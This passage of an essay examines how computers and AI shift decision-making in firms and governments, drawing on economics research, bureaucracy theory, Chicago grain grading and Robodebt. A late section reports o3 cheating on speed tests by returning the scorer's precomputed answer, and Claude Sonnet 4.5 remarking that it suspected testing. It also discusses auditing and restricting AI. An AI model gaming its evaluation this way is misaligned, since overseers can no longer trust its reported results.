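At the start, the insurer does best to give its clerks extended training. If knowledge becomes easier to acquire, for example because clerks can look up the rules on a screen, the insurer does best to train them fully, and they then decide 96 out of 100 claims themselves. If communication becomes easier, for example because clerks can send a file to the manager in seconds, the insurer does best to train them less and let managers decide more claims.

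The example also gives the span of control, the number of people who report to one manager. At the start, a manager who works 40 hours a week can answer 120 questions, enough for 12 clerks. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, the span rises to 30. When communication becomes easier instead, it stays at 12, because clerks ask twice as many questions but each question takes half as long to answer.

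If both costs fall by half, extended training is again the cheapest choice, at £110. Clerks decide the same claims as before, but one manager can now support 24 clerks. The insurer could cut half its managers without moving any decisions up or down the hierarchy, so the number of managers is a poor measure of who makes the decisions.

### What different computer systems did

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, studied about 300 large American firms. Those that used more computers also tended to rely on self-managing teams, give workers more say over how they did their jobs, and employ more educated people. Firms that combined computers with this kind of organisation were more productive than the sum of the separate effects would suggest. This was the opposite of what Leavitt and Whisler had predicted.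 But computers make it easier both to acquire knowledge and to communicate, so measuring computers as a whole shows only the net effect.

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) separated the effects of the two technologies. In 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries and asked how much they could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers combined the answers, from up to 950 plants, with records of the software each firm used.

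Two kinds of software made knowledge easier to acquire. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software gives a plant manager current figures on orders, stocks, staff and finances. Computer-aided design and manufacturing software helps production workers solve technical problems. Intranets, the private networks that connect a firm's sites, mainly made communication easier.

Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP than in firms without it, and about 0.19 less in firms with an intranet than in firms without one. A change of this size would move an average plant past roughly 7 or 8 of every 100 others, a modest effect for a single system. Design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for production workers and a wider span of control for plant managers. Intranets also seemed to reduce workers' autonomy, but this could easily be due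 to chance.

The finding is more convincing because the two systems had opposite effects, which other explanations do not predict. Both should have centralised decisions if they mattered mainly because they let headquarters monitor its plants, and decentralised them if they mattered mainly because they helped plants coordinate with each other.

Even so, firms that already trusted their plant managers may have been more likely to buy ERP. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, has its headquarters. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, presumably for reasons unrelated to how much they trusted their managers, and their plant managers had more autonomy. This supports the view that ERP increases plant managers' autonomy, but the size of the effect is less clear because the estimate was imprecise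 and many times larger than the one from the simple comparison.

More autonomy inside factories did not make the economy as a whole more equal. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, argues that computers made economic hierarchies steeper, although people had expected them to flatten hierarchies by giving everyone information. Information is only an input to decisions, and highly trained experts kept the important decisions for themselves. As computers made information easier to get, the people who knew how to use it became more valuable.

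### When AI records what a manager knows

ERP software gave a plant manager figures, but she still had to interpret them. If AI could learn to do that too, headquarters might no longer need her to make decisions. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI will centralise decisions for this reason.

Their title refers to a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planning fails because no planner can gather what people know about their own time and place. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which stock is not selling, and she would struggle to put much of it into words. Hayek concluded that people with such knowledge should make the decisions that depend on it.

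Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply this to a chain of cafés. A manager can spend time learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat. She has more reason to do so if she owns the café than if headquarters does, because as the owner she benefits from the knowledge even if she falls out with the chain. As long as the knowledge stays in her head, the ovens and tables are of little use without her, and the café does best if she controls it.

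AI can turn some of this knowledge into data by learning from sales records, messages and recordings of people at work. Headquarters can then have both the café and the knowledge needed to run it. Whether it should take control depends on how much it gains from running the cafés together, for example by sharing deliveries. The gain also depends on how many cafés headquarters can keep track of, since executives have limited attention. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that, among similar cafés, central ownership is sure to be more efficient if

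λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

*N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number whose information headquarters can process. λ is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés. α is the share of her effort's value that she could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership can also be better when λ is lower than this, for example if headquarters' own effort matters much more than the managers'.

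Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only 50, the condition holds once coordination makes a manager's effort about 2.4 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the effort only has to become about 1.2 times as valuable. AI therefore favours headquarters both by making local knowledge transferable and by helping headquarters use it.

Some retailers had centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, installed a system that scheduled when each shop would mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart connected its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each shop would stock. Both chains matched Leavitt and Whisler's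 prediction almost exactly, including its timing. But both sold standard products in similar shops, so local managers' knowledge was unusually easy to replace.

The broader evidence is weaker. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%, and that firms which invest heavily in computing tend to grow. But a large firm can let its local managers make decisions, as many of the manufacturers in Bloom and colleagues' study did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to later research whether firms that adopt AI move decisions to the centre.

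They accept that AI may centralise less where cases are rare, where a decision cannot wait for a reply from headquarters, or where the law requires a human such as a doctor or pilot to decide. Centralising is also harder because local knowledge goes out of date. A manager who no longer decides anything has little reason to notice that a new school has opened nearby, and if no one notices, headquarters cannot record it. AI would have to detect such changes itself, which it could do more easily from sales data than from a conversation at the counter.

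### When AI spreads what headquarters knows

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that staff at headquarters often hold the knowledge that is hard to write down. In a franchise, the local manager's instructions for running the restaurant are already in a manual, but the skill in marketing or managing suppliers belongs to the central staff. If AI makes that skill available to anyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan her stock without joining a chain.

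Goldfarb cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it at developing ideas for new products. This shows that one person can sometimes replace several, but not that the person will be independent. The participants worked for Procter & Gamble, which still decided which products to make. Goldfarb's other example, small sellers on Amazon's marketplace, are also not fully independent, because they choose what to sell but Amazon sets the terms.

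The two arguments are compatible, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge could also flow outwards. Much depends on whether the café chain keeps its model to itself or any café owner can rent an equally good one.

Within a firm, AI could act as either kind of technology in Garicano's model. In the call centre that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, AI worked like cheaper knowledge, because new agents could solve more problems without a manager. If the insurer instead lets an AI system answer its clerks' questions for £1 each, basic training costs £50 plus £20 for questions. The total of £70 is less than the £130 for extended training, so the clerks would learn to handle only the most common claims, and the AI would decide the rest. In both cases managers answer fewer questions. The call-centre agents could reject the AI's suggestions, but a clerk who has to follow the AI's answers,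 or knows too little to question them, has less discretion than before.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) uses a similar model of workers and problem solvers to study who gains from AI. The least knowledgeable people gain most if AI can only advise, because they get expert help and are still needed to do the work. If AI can work on its own, it competes with them, and the most knowledgeable people gain most because they can direct it. So a system that gives junior staff more autonomy today could take it away once it can do the work without them.

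*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on autonomy among software developers. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, gave leading contributors to public projects free access to its AI assistant. The researchers compared people who only just qualified with those who only just missed out. Those with the assistant spent a larger share of their activity on writing code and about a quarter less on managing projects. They also worked more on their own, and the effects were larger for less able programmers. This suggests that AI reduces the need for coordination, at least among people who mostly had no boss on these projects.

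### Fewer managers, or only announcements?

Predictions about middle managers have returned with AI. In October 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that by the end of 2026 one in five organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and remove more than half of their middle-management positions. This forecast covered just over two years, compared with thirty for Leavitt and Whisler's.

Several large companies have announced changes in that direction. Amazon said in September 2024 that it would raise the number of non-managers per manager by at least 15%, which means about 13% fewer managers for the same staff. In August 2025 a Google executive told employees that the company had 35% fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier. Many of those managers stayed at Google in non-managerial jobs. Neither figure measures an effect of AI. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained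 mainly of too many meetings and approvals. When the company cut 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, he told investors that the reason was its culture and not AI, at least not yet.

Spans of control, the number of people reporting to each manager, seem to be widening. In Gallup's surveys of American workers, the average was about 12 in 2025, up from about 11 the year before. But the average covers both firms that use AI and firms that do not, and companies also remove managers to save money.

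Two studies of AI use in individual firms found different patterns in junior and senior employment. Babina and colleagues (2023), in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, found that in American firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s, the share of junior staff rose and the share of middle managers and senior staff fell. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed workers at about 285,000 American firms. They found that after 2023, firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment relative to other firms, mainly by hiring less, while senior employment kept growing.

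The difference may come from the technology. The AI of the 2010s mostly made predictions from data, such as which customers would leave, and firms hired young graduates to work with it. Generative AI can do some of those graduates' work. If a manager has ten junior staff and the firm stops replacing those who leave, she may soon have eight, and the firm will have more managers per worker. AI could therefore make a firm more top-heavy even while its executives talk about removing layers of management.

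None of these figures shows who makes decisions. In *The Flattened Firm*, Wulf (2012) returned to the companies that had flattened in the 1980s and 1990s and found that many of their chief executives had used the change to make more decisions themselves. The questions that Bloom and colleagues asked plant managers would be a better guide to AI's effects. If a plant manager could invest £50,000 without permission before her firm adopted AI and can invest only £10,000 afterwards, she has lost power, even if the firm has removed every layer between her and the chief executive.

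## Bureaucracy as a way of processing information

A plant manager knows things about her plant that headquarters does not, so her firm must either let her decide or have her send a report. Governments face the same choice with millions of people ministers will never meet. A tax office handles this by having everyone fill in the same form and applying the same rules to each one. Some writers see bureaucracy as an early kind of artificial intelligence, because an office of people following procedures can handle far more information than any of them could alone. If they are right, people already have centuries of experience trying to control such systems.

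### Weber's files and Simon's limited attention

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922, two years after his death. Besides the hierarchy and the written rules, he emphasised that each official has a defined area of responsibility and records every case in a file, so another official with the same training can pick up the file and carry on. Weber thought this made bureaucracy faster and more predictable than government by nobles or a ruler's friends. Bureaucracy was also deliberately impersonal. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, quotes Weber's remark that a fully developed bureaucracy keeps "love, hatred and every purely personal" feeling out of official work (*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, 2022).

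Weber doubted that rulers could fully control their officials. He compared a minister facing trained officials to an amateur facing experts. The minister has state power, but the officials' knowledge limits how far he can direct what the state does, and they can strengthen their position by keeping it secret.

Herbert Simon, whose forecasts about computers and managers were largely right about organisations, began with the limits of the individual. As a student in 1935, he studied how Milwaukee's school board and public works department jointly ran the city's playgrounds. The school board's staff wanted more money for play leaders, and the public works staff wanted more for maintenance. Economics had taught Simon that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but each side instead concentrated on the goals it was responsible for.

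In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that organisations make complicated problems manageable by giving each person a small part, along with the facts and goals to consider. People then look for an option that is good enough, because finding the best one would take too much attention. Whoever chooses the facts and goals can therefore influence an official's decision without giving an order.

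Simon thought a computer program could divide up a problem in much the same way. In January 1956 he and Allen Newell had designed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but had no computer to run it on. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) quotes Simon's account of how they ran it with people instead. They wrote the program's parts on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife and three children, the youngest of whom was nine, and to some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on one card when another part of the program called for it, and together they proved the theorems.

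### Forms, prices and models

Danzig treats bureaucracies, markets and machine learning systems as three kinds of artificial intelligence. All of them reduce complicated situations to a few standard inputs and look for patterns in these. They differ in how they get their information:

| | What it takes in | How it gets this | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Offers to buy and sell | People hope to profit from what they know | Harm to outsiders, such as pollution |
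| Bureaucracy | Entries on forms | Officials require people to supply them | Anything the form does not ask about |
| AI model | Text, images and other records | Developers collect what people made for other purposes | Situations that are rare in the records |

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) applies the comparison to the large models behind chatbots. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise will use less of it, without needing to know that a mine has closed. The price summarises what many people know, much as a large model summarises what many people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter draws on thousands of letters by earlier applicants.

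Such summaries are useful because they leave things out, but people who rely on them can overlook what is missing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks judged the economy by a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Large models have a similar weakness. Their developers train them to do well on average, so they tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in the training data. They may also give no sign that a case is unusual.

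Part of Danzig's argument is out of date. He wrote in 2022 that machines could find correlations but only people could understand causes. A system that runs a program, works out why it failed and repairs it is hard to describe as merely finding correlations. But his point about simplified inputs applies however clever the system is, because even a brilliant tax inspector who sees only the form cannot know what the taxpayer left off it.

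### Grading grain in Chicago

The grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago shows how a simplification can give one group power over another. *Nature's Metropolis* (Cronon, 1991) describes how grain used to travel in sacks, which kept each farm's crop separate. A buyer examined a sample and paid according to how clean and plump the grain was. Dockers had to carry every sack, which in St Louis added six to eight cents to the cost of a bushel.

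Railways brought grain to Chicago by the carload. Steam-powered elevators, tall warehouses with buckets on a moving belt, lifted it into bins and poured it out again into ships for half a cent a bushel. The elevator owners did not want to leave bins half empty, so they had to mix grain from different farms, and nobody could get their own grain back.

The Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, solved this problem in 1856. It sorted wheat into three categories, which it soon divided into grades by quality. A farmer who delivered wheat received a receipt for the same amount of the same grade. Because all wheat of one grade counted as identical, merchants could trade the receipts without moving or seeing the grain. Grades also removed a limit on the size of dealers' businesses. Hansen writes in *Middlemen in the Market for Grain* that dealers had previously needed a strong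 personal reputation with their clients, which limited how large their businesses could grow.

Farmers also benefited, because handling was cheaper and they now had a reason to clean their wheat. In 1852, a farmer with good, clean wheat had received about the same price as one who had deliberately mixed in dirt.

But wheat still varied within each grade. In 1860, No. 2 spring wheat had to weigh between 56 and 59 pounds a bushel, and anything lighter was "Rejected". Cronon gives an example in which an elevator owner mixes wheat from two farmers. If No. 2 sells for $1.00 a bushel and Rejected for 90 cents, the result is:

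| | Bushels | Weight per bushel | Grade | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer's wheat | 1,000 | 59 pounds | No. 2 | $1,000 |
| Second farmer's wheat | 1,000 | 55 pounds | Rejected | $900 |
| The mixture | 2,000 | 57 pounds | No. 2 | $2,000 |

The elevator owner gains $100 by mixing. He could gain $300, because the first farmer's wheat is heavy enough to bring 3,000 bushels of the lighter wheat up to 56 pounds, the minimum for No. 2. The profit comes from the extra weight of the first farmer's wheat, for which the farmer received nothing under the grading system. Narrower grades would have left less to gain from mixing, but they would have required more bins and split the market into smaller parts.

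Grading and a lack of competition together let the elevator owners keep this profit. If they had competed for grain, one of them could have offered the first farmer more. But each elevator had an exclusive contract with a single railway, and the ten to fifteen people who ran the large elevators worked closely together, so farmers had virtually no choice about where their wheat went.

Farmers felt that the elevator owners were robbing them but found it hard to say how. An inspector could have graded both loads correctly, and no elevator could operate without mixing grain. When farmers met at Bloomington in 1870 to demand reform, they attacked monopolies and high charges and asked for new canals, but did not discuss the details of grading. Chicago's newspapers and grain traders, who knew the business from the inside, led the campaign against the elevators.

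A state law of 1867 had achieved nothing. Grain elevator owners had apparently bribed legislators to weaken it, and enforcing it required someone to sue the owners, which nobody in the trade was willing to risk. Illinois's new constitution of 1870 declared the elevators public and required those in Chicago to publish how much grain of each grade they held. The Board of Trade had drafted most of the constitution's article on elevators. In 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the state's right to limit what elevators charged.

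Farrell and Fourcade (2023) write in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that grain buyers created categories that gave them an advantage over farmers. In Cronon's more complicated account, the Board of Trade set the grades, and its members generally wanted honest grading because most of them both bought and sold grain. The elevator owners made money from the grades because they handled the wheat itself and could exploit differences that the receipts did not show.

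### What states make visible

The political scientist James Scott showed in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) how governments gained power from similar simplifications. An official who did not know a village could hardly tax its land or conscript its young men, because local people had their own names, measures and rules about who could use which field. Governments therefore made society "legible", as Scott called it, by introducing permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers.

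Governments also changed the world to match their records. In the late eighteenth century, Prussian and Saxon foresters began to value forests by how much timber they would yield, and later replaced many mixed woods with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew well, partly because the old woods had enriched the soil. In the second, yields fell by 20 to 30% in some places. Villagers immediately lost grazing, firewood and medicinal plants, which the foresters' accounts had never included.

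People can at least protest against a category they can see. Farrell and Fourcade give the example of American lending. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely considered a person's sex, race or marital status, and many refused loans in poor, mainly Black neighbourhoods. Anyone could see these refusals on a map, and the people they harmed were often neighbours. Lenders then moved to individual credit scores, and some now use obscure signals such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Applicants refused for such a reason will struggle to discover it, or to find others in the same position.

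Whoever sets an AI system's categories and objectives is therefore likely to gain from it. A social media company that sets its software to keep people scrolling will sell more advertising, whether or not its users are glad they spent the time. The grain trade suggests that people who can see what the categories hide may also gain. For example, a company that sells employers a score for each job applicant may know when the score is unreliable, while employers and applicants see only the number.

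People harmed by such a system may know that something is wrong but ask for the wrong remedy, as the Illinois farmers did. Their best allies may be insiders, like the grain traders, or rival firms that lose money because of the same practice.

AI can also make much finer categories than those on a form, so two borrowers whom a bank once treated alike may get different offers. This could help the safer borrower, as a separate grade for 59-pound wheat would have helped the first farmer. But a lender that knows how much each customer is willing to pay could use the same detail to charge more. Competition will affect who benefits, as with grain.

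### Supervising AI like a junior official

Danzig argues that organisations should supervise AI more like a junior official than like other machines. Engineers typically test a machine before they approve it, and afterwards check mainly for wear. A junior official also has to pass tests, but then serves a probation. Superiors audit her work and expand or reduce her duties depending on how well she does. Danzig thinks AI needs this continuous assessment because it changes over time and meets situations that no test anticipated. An insurer could start by letting an AI system settle only small claims, and raise or lower the limit according to its record.

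Audits can be less reassuring for AI than for a person, because one system may make so many decisions. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That means fewer than 20 mistakes a year for an official who decides 2,000 cases, but could mean almost 10,000 for an AI system that decides a million. If most of the mistakes are in unusual cases, a random sample may also miss a serious problem, so auditors need to look for such cases deliberately. AI is easier to audit in one way, because auditors can submit the same case twice with a single detail changed, whereas an official might remember the first version.

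The comparison is weaker on incentives. An official on probation works carefully partly because she wants to keep her job, but an AI system has no salary or pension to lose. Taking duties away from it limits the damage it can do but doesn't give it a reason to be careful, so the incentive has to fall on the firm that built the system or the one that uses it. Probation should also start again when the developer replaces the model, since the new version may behave differently in the same job.

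Danzig expects failures of AI to lead to regulation, as failures of markets have. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the stock market crash of 1929, and tightened its rules for companies after the internet bubble burst in 2001. These examples leave out failures that led to no effective regulation, and the Illinois law of 1867 shows that a first attempt can be useless. Farrell and colleagues stress that such controls came only from long efforts by people inside and outside the industries. Danzig warns that societies had centuries to develop controls on markets and bureaucracies and will have much less time with AI. He recommends training many more of the lawyers, economists and auditors who will have to regulate it.

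### States and companies as artificial agents

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people have already built powerful artificial agents, namely states and corporations. He takes the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who described the state in 1651 as an "artificial man". A state can borrow money, sign treaties and go to war, and its commitments can outlast everyone who made them. In 2015, for example, the British government paid off bonds it had issued to finance the First World War, on which taxpayers had been paying interest for about a century.

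Runciman thinks people accepted only partial control over these agents because they wanted things that no individual could provide, such as lasting security. Voters can replace a government, but the new one inherits the old one's debts, treaties and departments. Shareholders can replace a company's directors, but the new ones still face pressure to make a profit. Runciman is therefore especially concerned with what states and corporations will do with AI. Danzig similarly expects the most urgent problems to come from how bureaucracies and markets use it.

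States may be a misleading precedent, however, because they have always needed people's cooperation. This helped people gain more control over them, though it often took generations.

Farrell's *AI as Governance* distinguishes between AI as a tool of existing institutions and AI as a new form of governance alongside markets, bureaucracy and democracy. Runciman's concern about states and companies applies mainly to AI as a tool. If AI is a new form of governance, it matters more whether an AI system can act on its own.

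### Is a large model an agent?

Farrell and colleagues call the debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see these models as a way for people to use information that other people have produced. Shalizi, one of the four, says more bluntly that language models have no beliefs, plans or intentions, and don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does. When a user tells a model to be an agent, it produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. He thinks fearing that such a model will run out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

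This is a reasonable description of a model that only continues a piece of text. But developers now build models into software that carries out their output as commands, returns the results and repeats until the task is finished. A system that keeps changing a program until the program passes its tests has a goal in the same limited sense as a thermostat, which measures the temperature and acts to correct it. Developers also reward models for completing tasks, so they no longer learn only to imitate what people have written. Shalizi acknowledges that developers can train a model to depart from its source text, but he does not think this makes it an agent.

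The long tasks that AI systems complete in METR's tests are evidence that they can work without a person directing every step, but not that they choose tasks for themselves. In 2025 METR also reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had cheated on some tests. When asked to make a program faster, it found the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned that instead. The system was clearly pursuing something other than what its users wanted. But officials do this too when their superiors judge them by a number. In China, for example, local officials have exaggerated economic growth because their promotion depended on it.

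Other evidence suggests that AI systems do not pursue hidden goals very consistently. Hägele and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the longer models reasoned, the more their mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. A system with a fixed goal of its own should fail more consistently. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle become an agent in the way people are, though in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it. Five months later, Farrell (2025) acknowledged in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* that the models had improved, but kept to the argument.

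By 2026 many AI systems act towards a goal for hours, which makes it hard to deny that they are agents in some sense, though there is much less evidence that they have lasting goals of their own. A social technology can also act. A company does, often in ways that no single employee intended. So even if AI resembles a bureaucracy, people may still find it hard to control.

On both views, whoever chooses an AI system's objectives has power over the people it affects, even if the system does not pursue those objectives exactly. Supervisors also have to keep checking the system after they approve it, because people will learn to manipulate a passive system and an active one may find its own shortcuts.

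The dispute matters more for what else supervisors should do. If AI is only a new way of organising information, publishing records and encouraging competition, as reformers demanded in Illinois, could solve much of the problem. If it can act on goals that nobody intended, good behaviour during probation is weaker evidence that it will behave well later. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. If AI can act on unintended goals, supervisors would also need to restrict which accounts, computers and records it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend such restrictions, although they regard AI as a normal technology.

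## Replacing officials with AI

In September 1972 President Nixon's staff gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the Internal Revenue Service, a list of political opponents whose taxes they wanted him to investigate. Walters took the list to the Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, so Walters locked it in a safe. Nixon could dismiss both men, but he would still need officials to carry out the audits.

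Rulers depend on officials partly because officials know more about their work than the people who give them orders, as Weber observed of ministers and their officials. Officials also have discretion. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) quotes the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued that police officers, welfare workers and tax inspectors in effect make policy, because written rules never cover every situation they meet. Finally, officials can refuse, as Walters did.

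Refusal matters most when a government orders violence. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Officials' ability to refuse orders is an unreliable check, though. Dictatorships survive because most officials do as they are told, and officials also resist good orders. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many officials in the South obstructed desegregation for years.

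### The prediction that AI will obey

In *Where We Are Headed*, Ball (2025) predicts that AI will remove much of this resistance. He starts with companies, where a chief executive's order passes through several layers of managers. Some misunderstand it, while others dislike it and ignore it or carry it out half-heartedly. If five layers each pass on 90% of what they receive, only 59% of the original order reaches the bottom. AI agents, meaning systems that can plan and carry out work on a computer, could all receive the order directly, and Ball expects millions of them to obey it without question.

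Ball expects such organisations to be more top-heavy and therefore more variable, since fewer people could soften a leader's bad decision. He also applies the argument to the American presidency. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory hold that the president personally controls all the powers of the executive branch. Ball thought AI might make this possible in practice by the end of Donald Trump's term. Soon after making this argument, Ball joined the White House and became the main drafter of its AI Action Plan.

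Ball does not expect agents to be perfectly reliable, and he thinks people will still have to handle exceptions. His prediction is therefore strongest for routine work. But orders to a tax office or an army often cause the most trouble in exceptional cases, where officials have the most discretion.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) considers AI that could handle those cases too, performing as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive work. Governments so far use AI mostly to sort information and support human decisions, but such systems could act as "artificial bureaucrats". To analyse a policy, one copy could read the licensing rules while another checked court rulings and a third wrote to outside experts. A human official would then approve or reject the result.

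Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to build an agency from advanced AI. AI agents could fill the posts in an ordinary hierarchy, or one vast system could do all the work, copying itself as needed. Either might treat people more fairly than present software does. The American tax service's automated checks fall heavily on low-paid workers who claim a particular tax credit, because their returns are simple enough for the software to process. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich and recognise harmless mistakes by the poor. But Bullock and colleagues warn that very few people might end up making the decisions unless governments deliberately involve others.

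### A state too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues draw on Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of this corridor by making either one too strong for the other to restrain.

The state becomes too strong if AI makes it easy to watch people and enforce rules. Governments have expanded before when supervision became easier. Samuel Hammond, one of the paper's three authors, discussed this earlier in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation. He cites research by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. The government first relied on small networks of people its leaders trusted. Railways and the telegraph then let politicians monitor distant officials,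 and the bureaucracy grew as these technologies spread.

Cheap monitoring also changes the effect of laws that nobody expected to be fully enforced. Drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police officers rarely mind. Tesla's driving software had learned the same habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the company had to recall it. A government that could see every small offence would have grounds to punish almost anyone, and could choose to punish its critics.

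The state becomes too weak if companies and private citizens adopt AI faster than it does. They could use AI to arrange their finances in ways that inspectors cannot follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could produce more activity than any government agency can track. Constitutional rights add to the imbalance because they restrict monitoring by governments more than by employers or landlords.

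A later essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series imagines the United States in the 2030s. Tax revenue falls as income moves from wages to capital and AI accountants make every return more complicated. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so people take their disputes to private arbitrators. Neighbourhoods buy drones and run their own surveillance.

Hammond's precedent for this scenario is the ride-sharing companies Uber and Lyft. Within five years, taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90% to about 10%, and the companies' rating systems did much of what public licensing had done. But in 2018 New York City capped the number of ride-sharing cars and set minimum pay for drivers. A government can therefore fall behind a new technology and then catch up, though it might have less time to do so with AI.

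Both failures could happen in the same country. A government might use AI to check every welfare claim while failing to tax or regulate the companies that supply the AI. Ball himself raised the second danger in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, where he worried about "power imbalances" if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion.

A government also needs more than good software to become powerful. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a tax department used a model to correctly identify fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for responding.

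### From caseworkers to system designers

Ordinary software has already replaced many officials, so there is some evidence about what happened to their discretion. Bovens and Zouridis studied this in two parts of the Dutch government. Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the applicants personally. If a shopkeeper kept poor accounts, they estimated his income themselves. They gave some women less than men because women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that he could pay for his own education.

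In the 1960s the department began using computers to store records and print letters. Automating one step forced the department to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that staff only had to type in the forms. Later, students entered the information themselves, and an official considered a case only if the student objected.

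Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer could once let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. From 1990, cameras and a central collection agency handled most cases. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis call the result a "system-level bureaucracy". Caseworkers lost their discretion, but programmers and legal specialists gained some because they had to turn vague terms in the law into exact instructions. A court later rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. A designer's mistake can affect every applicant in the country, rather than only those handled by one caseworker.

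By the mid-2010s, computers were making most routine decisions for the Dutch government. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers decided 77% of applications for child benefit in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people submit each year. After years of additions to the programs, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the code. This made the rules hard to control, even though ministers and senior managers still had to approve each new application of the technology.

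Zouridis and colleagues also found a new group with discretion, the data analysts who look for patterns that might indicate fraud. In *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) found that data analysts in the Dutch police were aware of public values but often did not act on them responsibly.

Mistakes spread more easily between automated agencies. Other Dutch agencies use the tax office's figure for a person's income to work out what to pay her. When an agency withdrew a wrong decision, its system sometimes could not delete it, so staff could only attach a note.

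This history partly contradicts Ball's prediction. Automation made junior staff follow instructions more closely, but many of those instructions came from technical specialists rather than from the top. A government that used AI models would add another group of specialists, the developers who trained the models, most of whom would work for private companies.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

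Two scandals show how much damage an obedient system can do. The first began in 2015, when the Australian government tested new software for finding people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The software compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match, it could divide the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and assume the person had earned the average in each.

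Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed benefits, even though she had earned nothing then and had reported this correctly.

Officials had previously investigated such differences, often by asking employers for records. The new scheme, which Australians called Robodebt, left recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. Australia's Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$2,000 each.

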